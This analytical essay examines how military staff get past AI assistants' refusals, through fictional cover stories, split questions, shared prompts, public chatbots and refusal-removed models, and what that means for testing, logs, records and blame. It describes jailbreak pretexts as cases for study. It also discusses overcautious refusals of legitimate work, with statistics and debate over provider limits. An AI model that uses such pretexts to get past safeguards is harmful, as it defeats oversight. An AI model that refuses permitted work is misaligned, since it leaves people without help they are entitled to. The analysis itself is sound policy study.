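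The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and non-exhaustive news searches up to 2 December found no report that the department had issued the update.

A staff assistant also falls outside the Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which does not apply to generative AI such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Officials intend to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI mature. Engineers can use the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for tests during development.

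The rules that do apply to a staff assistant are general. Under one of the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, its AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for safety and effectiveness within them. The principle doesn't specify which tests to run or when to repeat them. NSPM-11 also ordered officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national-security AI, but some of these methods may be classified.

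### What test evidence covers

The argument that workarounds take an assistant outside its test evidence has three premises:

1. Test evidence supports claims only about the conditions that testers tried, or about conditions that somebody has shown to be similar.
2. A workaround changes those conditions.
3. Nobody has shown that the new conditions are similar.

The test evidence therefore doesn't cover the result, though the result may still be correct. If the planner gets a list of warning signs by pretending to write a novel, she can't cite the platform's tests as a reason to trust it.

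The government's own definition of reliability implies a similar limit on what tests can support. The White House's June memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required "under given conditions". The department does reuse evidence when conditions are similar enough. In September 2026 Hegseth told the services not to repeat a counter-drone weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use case unless an important change has made it riskier, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must also use test results another service or agency has already cleared. By the same standard, a modified model is a different configuration, and writing a novel is arguably a different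 use case from planning a patrol.

Workarounds often put an assistant in untested conditions, but they don't always change the conditions that affect its accuracy. If the planner types a classified route into an unclassified assistant, she breaks the data rules, but her question is honest and ordinary, so the assistant should answer it about as well as usual. Adding true context isn't a workaround, but it may take the assistant outside tested conditions if no tester has tried that context.

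Testers can find out whether the new conditions are similar. In published tests, some jailbreaks barely reduced a model's accuracy and others removed most of it, so it would be rash either to assume similarity or to rule it out. EdgeRunner tested its altered models, and the results give some evidence about the military knowledge of those exact files, but not of other altered files.

The White House memorandum also directs agencies to adopt robust AI, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside intended operating conditions. A robust assistant might handle the planner's invented novel without trouble. But a claim of robustness also needs evidence, which testers can get only by trying unusual conditions, ideally including those that users create.

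### Objections to the argument

Testing free text is like running an opinion poll, in that testers choose a sample of requests and the result applies to other requests from the same population. The planner's honest question can therefore fall within the tested conditions even though no tester is likely to have typed her exact words. If an assistant answers 270 of 300 randomly sampled questions correctly, its accuracy on that population is about 90%, give or take 3.4 points. The margin accounts for chance in which questions the testers picked, but not for a different population, such as questions inside made-up stories.

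For the AI systems it covers, the Department of Defense manual calls for independent test data that represent real operations and allow for erroneous and unfamiliar inputs. If the testers of a staff assistant included fictional stories among the unfamiliar inputs, their results would give some indication of how the assistant would respond to the planner's story. The objection still has some force, because it is hard to know whether even an honest question belongs to the population of inputs that the tests represent unless somebody has defined that population.

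Providers also change their models, and after a large enough change the old test results no longer apply, even to users who do nothing unusual. This is a reason to control providers' changes too. Under NSPM-11, agencies must use contracts or other means to stop companies from materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, AI systems that personnel depend on. The memorandum doesn't define a material modification, so a provider and its customer could disagree about whether a small amount of retraining or a stricter filter counts. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* also tells cloud providers to follow rules on giving notice of significant changes.

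A provider's update is at least a single event with somebody in charge of it, and one notice can lead to new tests for everyone on the platform. If 1,000 users each invent a cover story, nobody is notified and there is no single change to test.

The limits of existing tests are a bigger problem for the argument. A workaround can't take the planner outside the tested conditions if nobody tested the assistant on questions like hers. Public accounts of how GenAI.mil's models were approved are mostly about security, and the main operational test manual excludes generative AI. The Department of Defense's test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

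The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that officials thought it unlikely to hire more people. This is a reason not to assume that anyone ran many tests of a staff assistant, though it doesn't show that anyone skipped them.

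The argument is still valid, but how much evidence a user loses by leaving the tested conditions depends on how much testing was done. The planner who moves from GenAI.mil to a public chatbot may lose very little evidence of accuracy but a good deal of evidence about security.

### Answers the model withheld

When a developer has trained a model to refuse a kind of request, more of the usual testing won't show how accurate its answers to those requests would be, because the testers see only refusals. A safety test may even count those refusals as passes. A planner who gets past a refusal therefore receives a kind of answer that the tests didn't cover.

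Suppose a model is given 200 test questions, refuses 80 and answers 108 of the other 120 correctly. It is 90% accurate on the questions it answered, but may not be on the 80 it refused. If it had answered all 200, it could have scored anywhere from 54% (108 right) to 94% (188 right). A larger test with the same proportions of right, wrong and refused answers would give the same range.

The range is wider for models that refuse more. GPT 5.2 answered 4.2% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. The researchers didn't report checking whether those answers were right. Even if they all were, the model's score with no refusals could have been anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

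The answers a model withholds may be worse than the ones it gives. Its training data may have gaps, and its developer has little reason to correct mistakes on questions the model is supposed to refuse. But much of what Army manuals contain is public, and a model may know it well. To find out, testers would need an authorised exception to get the answers and an expert to mark them.

### The planner's routes compared

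The planner's options differ in what they change and in who might find out.

| Route | What changed | Was a change request due? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adds true context | The input, perhaps within tested conditions | No | Anyone who reads the chat |
| She claims to be writing a novel | The input, which now has a false purpose | No, unless the baseline includes rules on prompts | Someone who reads the chat and knows her job |
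| She splits the question to hide its purpose | The input, and the assistant never gets the whole problem | No, unless the baseline includes rules on prompts | Someone who reads all the parts together |
| She pastes in the unit's shared prompt | The input, in the same way for everyone who uses the prompt | Yes, if the organisation controls shared prompts | Colleagues, or an operator who looks for repeated text |
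| She builds and shares a custom assistant | The saved instructions and perhaps the connected data | Yes, if the organisation controls shared assistants | Anyone who reads the instructions |
| She asks a second approved model | The model, which should have its own baseline and tests | No | The platform's operator |
| She uses a public chatbot on her phone | The model, system prompt, filters and data protection | No, the tool needs its own approval | The chatbot's provider, but not her unit |
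| She runs an informal modified model on her laptop | The weights and everything around them | No, the model needs its own approval | Probably nobody, unless someone inspects the laptop |

A configuration audit of the approved assistant would find nothing wrong in most of these cases. The model, system prompt and filters would still match the record after the user pretended her request was for a novel, or after she switched to her phone or laptop, because neither changes the approved system. An audit is best at finding changes inside that system, such as an edited system prompt or an unregistered custom assistant.

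The laptop would be a problem even if she ran a model that nobody had altered to refuse less. People often compress models to fit them on small machines. The operational test manual requires testers to consider how compression or conversion affects a model when they move it to different hardware. Test results from a data centre may therefore not apply to a compressed copy of the same model.

### Refusals that nobody reports

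Testers learn about mistaken refusals partly from the users who encounter them. If the planner reports the refusal, someone can add her question to the test set, ask the provider for a change or propose a new line for the system prompt. If she works around it without reporting it, the assistant will probably also refuse the next planner who asks a similar question.

Suppose 100 planners meet the same mistaken refusal, and one in ten of those who can't get past it reports it. If nobody gets past it, testers receive about ten reports. If 40 planners find a workaround and don't report the refusal, testers receive about six. The loss may be worse than four missing reports, because the 40 probably include the most skilled and persistent users. Their successful wording might have shown testers which facts the assistant lacked.

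Bad answers can go unreported in the same way. If the planner discovers that the list she got by pretending to write a novel left out an important sign, she can't report the omission without admitting the pretense. The people who run the assistant may take the lack of complaints as evidence that it works well.

They could search stored chats for refusals without waiting for reports, but the chats alone wouldn't show which refusals blocked needed work. The chats also wouldn't include the questions that experienced users have stopped asking or now ask on their phones.

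Someone also has to act on what users report. The GAO surveyed ten officials building AI systems for the department, including tools for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The council on responsible AI, where parts of the department can share such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including writing guidance on generative AI, had got in the way, Military Times reported. During the gap, officials in four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

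### Practical drift

A workaround that nobody reports can become a unit's normal way of working. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, described how such habits can end in disaster. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and the crew of a US radar plane responsible for controlling aircraft in the area did not stop them.

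Snook attributes the shootdown partly to practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. For example, the rules required helicopter crews to change radio frequency when they entered the no-fly zone. Over time the crews had got used to staying on the earlier frequency, and the controllers had accepted it. The fighter pilots were on a different frequency, so they and the helicopter crews couldn't hear each other.

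In his account, planners write rules for situations in which several groups depend closely on each other. On most days the groups don't, so the rules seem a nuisance and each group develops habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the habits spread. When the groups do come to depend on each other, each acts as though the others were still following the rules.

Something similar could happen with a shared prompt. Suppose an engineer writes one to get past a refusal, and it produces good answers for months. The platform's testers assume that people ask questions in their own words, and the commander assumes that the testers tested the assistant the way his staff use it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they are wrong once staff use the shared prompt. If a model update then makes the answers worse, the people who know about the update may not know about the prompt.

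The parallel fails in some important ways. The procedures in Iraq were meant to coordinate the groups that drifted away from them, whereas a refusal usually comes from a company's training and has nothing to do with coordinating a military staff. Getting around a mistaken refusal may therefore remove no protection. Drift is also a shared habit that builds up over time. A planner who lies to a chatbot once hasn't drifted, and users who hide their workarounds from each other may never develop a common practice.

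The fighter pilots had only minutes to identify the helicopters, while the planner can often phone an engineer before the patrol leaves. Snook also worked backwards from a disaster, so his account can't show how often drift leads to one. The operation in Iraq had gone on for about three years before the shootdown. No workaround past an AI refusal is publicly known to have led to a military accident.

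## What the logs show and who answers for the result

Suppose the planner gets her list of warning signs, the patrol relies on it, and a bomb injures two soldiers because the list left out a sign an engineer would have recognised. An investigator will want to know where the list came from and why the planner trusted it. How much the investigator can find out depends on how she got past the refusal.

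### What an investigator needs

To reconstruct a decision that relied on an AI answer, an investigator needs to know:

- who the user was;
- the time of each message;
- the full exchange, including refusals and abandoned attempts;
- the model version, with the system prompt, filters and settings then in force;
- which documents the assistant searched, if any, and in which versions;
- what the user and others did with the answer.

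The timestamps show whether the answer came before or after the decision. If it came after, the planner may only have wanted support for a road she had already chosen. The full exchange matters because the final answer alone looks like a reply to a plain question, even if the assistant refused nine earlier attempts.

An investigator can't make up for a missing answer by asking the question again. The provider may have replaced the model, and most assistants choose their words partly at random, so even the same version can answer the same question differently. If the model leaves out the crucial sign in one answer out of ten, an investigator who asks ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the omission. The investigator would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

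Chat logs don't usually show what people did with an answer. The planner might have copied the list into the patrol's orders unchanged, checked it against a manual or shown it to her commander. To find out, the investigator would have to read emails and the orders, and ask the people involved what they remember.

Solomon's policy memo proposes a decision log that would partly fill this gap for crisis-sensitive and strategic uses. A senior officer would approve each output before anyone used it, and the log would hold the prompt, the output and a brief justification. She also wants a central log, kept for at least five years, that links every output to a time and a supervising person. The decision log alone would leave out the model version and any earlier refusals, although the central log might include them. Her approval rule may not cover a patrol's choice of road, which may not count as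 strategic.

### What survives on each route

The table below assumes that the approved platform stores whole exchanges under each user's name.

| Route | What the platform's log shows | What the investigator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| She adds true context | The refusal, her explanation and the answer | How she used the list |
| She claims to be writing a novel | The refusal, the false story and the answer | Her real purpose |
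| She splits the question to hide its purpose | All the parts, perhaps in separate chats | How she combined the answers |
| She pastes in the unit's shared prompt | The prompt and the answer | Who wrote the prompt, and which refusal it was meant to avoid |
| She asks a second approved model | A refusal from one model and an answer from the other | A link between the two, unless the platform's log connects them |
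| She uses a public chatbot on her phone | The refusal | The answer, unless she or the company kept it, and probably the exact model version |
| She runs an informal modified model on her laptop | The refusal | The answer, unless the laptop's software saved it |

If the planner uses her own phone or laptop, the official log ends with a refusal. Anyone who reads only that log will probably conclude that the safeguard worked and she gave up. An investigator might not think to ask for her phone, and she could delete the chat before anyone did.

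Unlike the phone, the laptop probably still holds the exact model file if the investigator finds it intact, and the file can be run as often as necessary. But the investigator can see what the planner typed only if her software kept a history.

### A complete log that misstates the purpose

The false story is the easiest case to misread, because nothing is missing from the log. Only the purpose in it is false.

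An investigator who already suspects her can work out what the chat was for, because the account belongs to someone who plans routes, she opened the chat on the afternoon before the patrol, and phrases from the answer appear in the patrol's orders. An analyst who doesn't have those other documents, and is sorting thousands of chats to learn what staff use the assistant for, would probably file this one under fiction or private use. The people who run the platform could then underestimate how many planners need help with buried bombs.

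The story also makes it harder to decide whether the model made a mistake. A short list of vivid details may be a fair answer to a novelist even if it would be dangerous for a patrol to use. To find out whether the story caused the omission, the investigator would need to compare the answer with the model's answer to the same question asked honestly. Because the model refuses the honest question, this comparison requires an authorised exception.

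The planner also loses evidence in her favor. If she had given her real reason and received the same bad list, the log would support her claim that she asked a proper question and got a wrong answer. Because the log gives the novel as her reason, she has to persuade the investigator that the only written statement of her purpose is false.

### What the companies can see

On government networks, the model's developer doesn't always have a copy of the exchange for an investigator to examine. The clearest public description is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit over Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Software on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score,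 but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block a request or change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also cannot directly see how the department uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The department had earlier justified treating the company as a supply-chain risk partly by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, but it has since backed away from that claim. The court listed these technical facts as undisputed, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

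If the planner had used Claude Gov, the investigator would therefore have to request her chat from the department or the partner running the platform. The risk score might help locate it, but the court's order doesn't specify whether anyone stores the prompt's text with the score. Without the text, the score would show only that software had rated something she typed as risky.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company delivers its models only through the cloud, runs filters that it can update, and involves staff with security clearances. It expects this to let it verify independently that the department stays within the agreed limits. Checking this would seem to require seeing some of what users ask, but the company doesn't explain how much its staff can read or who keeps the logs. The agreement covers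 classified networks, so its terms may not apply to ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil.

The investigator would also need a record of changes to OpenAI's filters. Without it, if the platform blocked a question on Monday and answered it on Tuesday, the investigator could wrongly conclude that a change in the planner's wording had made the difference.

If the planner used a public chatbot, the investigator would need her cooperation or a legal way to get the chat from the company, which might already have deleted it.

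### When a chat is an official record

Even a complete log may not last until the investigation. How long it lasts depends partly on whether the chat is a federal record, which an agency may destroy only under an approved schedule.

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, federal law and department instructions require staff who create a record of official business in a private messaging account to copy it to their official account at the time, or to forward a complete copy within 20 days. This preserves the record but doesn't make using the private account acceptable.

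The rule covers messaging accounts, and it is unclear whether a private chatbot account counts as one. If it does, the planner would have to forward the whole exchange, because a copy of the list alone would not show how she got it. She could also meet the twenty-day deadline and still hand over the chat long after the explosion, since the patrol might leave the next morning.

The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, has issued a memo with guidance on AI, which Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether prompts and answers are records depends on what happens to them, for instance whether staff rely on them in a decision, share them or put them into an agency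 system. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record, so an answer that nobody acts on probably isn't one. Saved prompts and answers are likely to be records if staff use them for official business.

The planner's list would therefore probably be a record once she had saved it in the unit's files and put it in the patrol's orders. Her chat is less likely to be kept. The memo allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If officials classed her chat this way, they could lawfully delete it when she finished the orders, before the patrol left. The investigator would then have the list but not the refusal or the story about the novel.

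A chat on her phone might never become a record. Under the memo, an agency hasn't necessarily received information that a service such as ChatGPT merely stores. To receive it, the agency generally has to download it or otherwise capture it in its own system, and use it officially. If the planner read the list on her phone and wrote the orders from memory, the agency might not have received it. But she relied on the answer for an official decision, and that favours treating it as a record. Under the memo, such judgements are mainly up to each agency.

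The memo treats audit trails, which log everything a user does in a system, in much the same way. An agency can store them without making them federal records, but they become records when the agency collects them for a purpose such as an investigation. An investigator could therefore protect the planner's log by collecting it after the explosion. Until then, if the log isn't a record, the agency doesn't need an approved schedule to delete it.

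Guidance the U.S. Army (2025) issued a year earlier appears to require more. It makes the owners of AI systems responsible for capturing and managing the records these systems generate, and their duties cover all user interactions, including prompts and generated content. The Army also warns that features that speed up work can let people get around record-keeping rules on a large scale.

Australia's guidance comes closer to what the investigator needs. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide, based on risk, which answers to keep, along with the prompts, inputs and sources behind them. The risk would presumably justify keeping all of these for a list of bomb signs given to a patrol, but might not for a draft award citation.

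### What people mean by accountability

Someone who asks who is accountable for the soldiers' injuries may want an explanation of why the list was wrong and why anyone trusted it. Or they may want somebody to be liable, which means facing punishment or legal consequences. They may also want correction, meaning changes to the organisation's tools, rules or training so that the next patrol is safer.

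An organisation can provide one of these without the others. It could demote the planner but leave the assistant refusing the next planner's question, or fix the assistant without punishing anyone. The aims can also conflict, because a planner who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. Her silence matters most when the log contains a false story, since she may be the only person who can explain it.

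The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the Anthropic case describes a correction that didn't depend on finding anyone at fault. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was dissatisfied with the solution. Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses Claude Gov, so it would probably learn of a similar problem there only if someone reported it.

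### The argument that the user is responsible

The argument for holding the planner who invented the novel responsible is that a person who knowingly bypasses a safeguard should answer for the consequences. She knew from the refusal that the assistant wasn't supposed to answer, and she chose to deceive it when she could have phoned an engineer.

Her secrecy strengthens the argument. She did not tell her commander that the list came from a chatbot that had been told it was helping a novelist, so he lost the chance to have it checked and catch the mistake. She would be at fault for this even if the assistant's refusal had been silly.

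But knowing about a refusal is different from knowing that an answer will be wrong. The assistant declined because people who plant bombs might misuse the information, but the soldiers came to harm because the information was incomplete, and the refusal gave her no particular warning of that. The false story should have worried her more than the refusal did, because she knew she had asked for something to put in a novel.

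A refusal isn't an order either, because software has no rank. An order not to use the assistant for route planning would bind the planner, as would a rule against entering false information. If she broke such an order or rule, she is responsible for that whether or not the refusal was correct. If no such order or rule applied, the case against her has to rest on her carelessness with the list and her silence about where it came from.

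The argument would also apply to a planner who truthfully explains that she is protecting a patrol. She too met a refusal, wanted the answer anyway and found a way to get it. But few people would call her reckless for explaining herself, even if her list turned out to be wrong. Getting past the refusal therefore can't be the whole reason for blaming the planner who lied. She is to blame for the deception, for any rule she broke and for what she failed to check.

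Whether the lie changed the list also matters. If the model would have left out the sign even when answering her honest question, she still did something wrong, but the lie didn't cause the omission. The soldiers might still have been safe if she had accepted the refusal and called an engineer. If the model left the sign out because it was writing for a novelist, the lie contributed much more directly to the injuries. Only the authorised comparison could distinguish these cases, so a disciplinary hearing that relied on the log alone might never establish which one occurred.

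### The commander's share

Other people may have contributed. Her commander might have set a deadline that left her no time to use anything except the assistant, or known that his staff invented cover stories and said nothing because the work got done. Officials might have received ten reports of the same mistaken refusal and ignored them. A commander who gives someone a task without a usable way to do it shares responsibility for how she does it. This defence is weaker if the planner could have phoned an engineer.

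If a commander encourages staff to lie to the assistant and a planner does so carelessly, both can deserve serious blame for the same injury, and the commander's share doesn't have to reduce the planner's. Investigators sometimes look for one person to hold responsible, and the planner is the easiest to find because her name is beside every message in the log. The commander's deadline and the officials' inaction are in other files, if anyone recorded them at all.

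The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

The term fits only part of the planner's case. She couldn't control the model's training, its refusal or the gaps in its knowledge, but she fully controlled what she told it and whom she warned. The term fits the payroll clerk better, because if he pastes in a shared prompt without knowing that someone wrote it to avoid a refusal, the log will look as though he deceived the model himself. Blaming him would protect whoever wrote the prompt and whoever let it spread.

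Solomon worries about the opposite outcome, in which people escape blame by pointing at the AI and so act more recklessly. She proposes that whoever approves a recommendation be legally and ethically responsible for the result. That would settle in advance who is liable, and an approver who had to read the prompt would notice that the novel was a pretext. But an officer who approves a hundred outputs a day under time pressure could also become a crumple zone, especially if he can't check whether a list of bomb signs is complete.

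Under international law, command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine wouldn't apply to the planner's case, because injuries to the commander's own soldiers from an enemy bomb aren't a war crime by his staff. It could apply if staff used an AI answer in an unlawful attack, but someone under his command would still have to have committed a crime.

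Armed forces also hold commanders responsible for their units in a broader sense, through career setbacks and administrative penalties. They can do so even when a commander's own people deceived her, as happened on a US warship in 2023.

### The hidden network on USS Manchester

Before USS Manchester, a small warship built for coastal waters, left San Diego in April 2023, its chief petty officers secretly fitted a Starlink satellite dish to the outside. Chiefs are senior enlisted sailors who supervise much of a ship's work, and the group's leader, Grisel Marrero, was the highest-ranking enlisted sailor aboard and had a background in Navy intelligence. Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) reports that they used the connection to text home, check sports scores and stream films, while the rest of the crew had restricted internet access.

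The deck logs don't mention the installation, because the chiefs did it during a period of work aloft for which the ship didn't record individual duties. When sailors noticed a strange network on their phones, Marrero renamed it to look like a wireless printer. She denied several times to the captain, Commander Colleen Moore, that the network existed, and removed a note about it from the captain's suggestion box. Moore had the inside of the ship searched more than once, found nothing, and in July told the crew there was no secret network.

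On 18 August a civilian technician found the dish while installing an authorised satellite system. Moore heard about it six days later, because the officer who had photographed the dish consulted mentors about what to do before reporting it. Marrero and another chief then altered charts of the network's data use to make it look as if they had used it only in port. Moore thought the charts looked doctored, and the genuine billing statements showed use at sea. Marrero confessed on 26 August.

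The company's records exposed this lie because they covered the same facts as the false charts. There is no second record to check the planner's invented novel against. Her log is genuine, and the investigator can challenge the story in it only with evidence about her job and what she did with the answer.

Marrero pleaded guilty at a court-martial to dereliction of duty and making false official statements. The court also convicted her of obstructing justice and reduced her by one rank. The false-statement charges concerned what she told her captain, not the disguised name of the network. Likewise, a planner would probably get into more trouble for lying to an investigator about her list than for lying to a chatbot to get it.

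The other chiefs received little punishment, as far as the public knows. Seventeen had paid for the service and two more knew about it, according to *Navy Confirms Just One More Chief, Officer Punished for Illicit Wi-Fi Network* (2024). Investigators recommended formal letters for 11 of them, which would probably have ended their chances of promotion. The squadron commander, Captain Douglas Meagher, ordered disciplinary hearings for everyone involved. Eighteen chiefs and one officer had hearings, and the Navy confirmed a letter of instruction for one chief and a milder letter of concern for the officer. Meagher's tougher approach appears to have led to less punishment than the investigators had recommended.

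Moore also received a letter of instruction, and lost her recommendation to command a larger ship. Meagher considered that the chiefs had conspired against her while her second-in-command was new and temporary, and wrote that she deserved a chance to recover. The investigators had criticised an officer who heard a hint about hidden equipment and asked no questions. The Navy held responsible both the people who ran the network and some who failed to notice or report it.

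Some of the chiefs reportedly believed the captain had approved the network. The investigating officer rejected this excuse because only chiefs could use the network and Marrero had disguised its name. A clerk who openly uses a shared AI prompt on a supervisor's recommendation might have a better excuse.

The comparison with AI is limited because the chiefs had different motives and clearer rules. They wanted entertainment and contact with home, and no one could have mistaken a hidden dish on a warship for ordinary use of an approved tool. The planner wants to keep a patrol alive, and she may be using a platform her superiors told her to use. Her motive might well bring a lighter punishment, although the injuries could bring a heavier one. By contrast, KPBS's *'Heinous and egregious conduct' among one ship's chiefs in illegal Wi-Fi scheme* (2024) reports that investigators found no compromise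 of the Manchester or its operations, so the Navy punished the chiefs for the risk they took and the lies they told.

Less is known about whether the Navy corrected the conditions that let the scheme go on for four months. Meagher planned a meeting to reset standards among the chiefs and to decide whether to split the group up. The Navy didn't answer when a reporter asked if it had done so.

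## Removing refusals, policing workarounds or recording exceptions

The Navy had no duty to give the chiefs on the Manchester what they wanted, so it could remove the dish and punish them. The planner's case is harder because the patrol needs the answer that her assistant refused to give. An armed force that wants fewer such workarounds could have refusals removed from its models, leave the limits to the companies that build the models, police unapproved tools, supply better approved ones, or let users override a refusal if the override is recorded. It could combine most of these options.

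### Models built to refuse less

If the approved assistant answers the planner's honest question, she has no reason to pretend she is writing a novel. The log then shows her real purpose, and testers can include questions like hers in their tests. None of the other options would fix as many of these problems at once.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, so they would train military models without the safety examples that teach a model to refuse such questions. Developers also train models not to harass people, reveal personal information or impersonate someone unlawfully. The researchers would keep many of these behaviours and drop only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

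It is hard to decide which behaviours those are. A team planning a hostage rescue may need personal details about the hostages, and staff planning a lawful ruse need help deceiving an enemy. A model that helps them will probably also help a soldier who wants a colleague's home address, unless something outside the model checks who is asking.

The researchers also counted how often EdgeRunner's altered models refused non-military prompts known to be harmful. The most lightly altered version refused about 95% of these, the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57%, and one that answered 93.1% refused only 10%. A fall was expected, because the alteration was meant to reduce refusals of such prompts, but it means the altered models had probably also lost some of the behaviour the researchers want to keep.

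They could reply that this is why armed forces need purpose-built models. A developer who controls the training can include examples of both kinds, for example by pairing the planner's question with an answer and the request for a home address with a refusal. That may well work, but EdgeRunner has not published results for a model built this way.

Removing runtime filters would achieve less, though the researchers presume it would be fairly easy in a military deployment. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet had answered every question that got a blank reply, its answer rate would have risen only from 46.6% to 59.4%.

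A model that answered all legitimate questions would remove the reason for most cover stories, split questions and shared prompts, and for downloading a modified model. It would not stop anyone from typing a classified route into an unclassified system. It would also do little about people who use outside tools because those tools are faster or have more features. In the earlier illustration, removing every refusal would have reduced moves to unapproved tools only from 10,900 to 10,000.

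### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department of War to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This language doesn't change a model's trained refusals, but a document that emerged in September suggests the department had wanted to change those too.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of an agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, for OpenAI to build prototypes for the military. The outlet obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables would include work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

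OpenAI and the department deny that the final contract contains this phrase. An OpenAI spokesperson said the department had proposed it in a draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

The denials warrant caution. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the outlet hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not the final one. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a version with the same number. Neither side has released the text it says is correct.

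It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but the company's own denial supports the claim that the department asked for it. It is also unclear what the department would have received, because the document doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing or what refusal rate counts as minimal. Even GPT 5.2 might refuse only about 1% of a typical user's requests, which a supplier could already call minimal. A buyer who wants the planner's question answered would do better to agree on two sets of test questions, one that the model should answer and one that it should still refuse, with a target for each.

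### Keeping the provider's limits

Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the department's broader terms, which allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.

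The two sides describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account friendly to the administration, reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Michael may have meant the terms for ordinary customers.

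One good argument for letting a provider keep some limits is that it sees how its model fails for many customers, and may know better than any one of them where the model is unreliable. A trained refusal also applies when a commander is in a hurry and nobody has read the rules. In court, Anthropic also said that the supply-chain law was aimed at things like sabotage and malicious code, whereas the company openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

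The department objects that it can't plan an operation around software that may decline to help. In a memo, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote switch.

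On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the department by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive. He also wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

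The department could test each new version before installing it, and keep the old one if the new one refuses too much. That would work for a while, but a force that turned down several updates would fall behind.

If training a model to decline a task counts as manipulating it, as the majority's reading suggests, any provider whose model refuses work the department considers authorised could face the same treatment as Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point about domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

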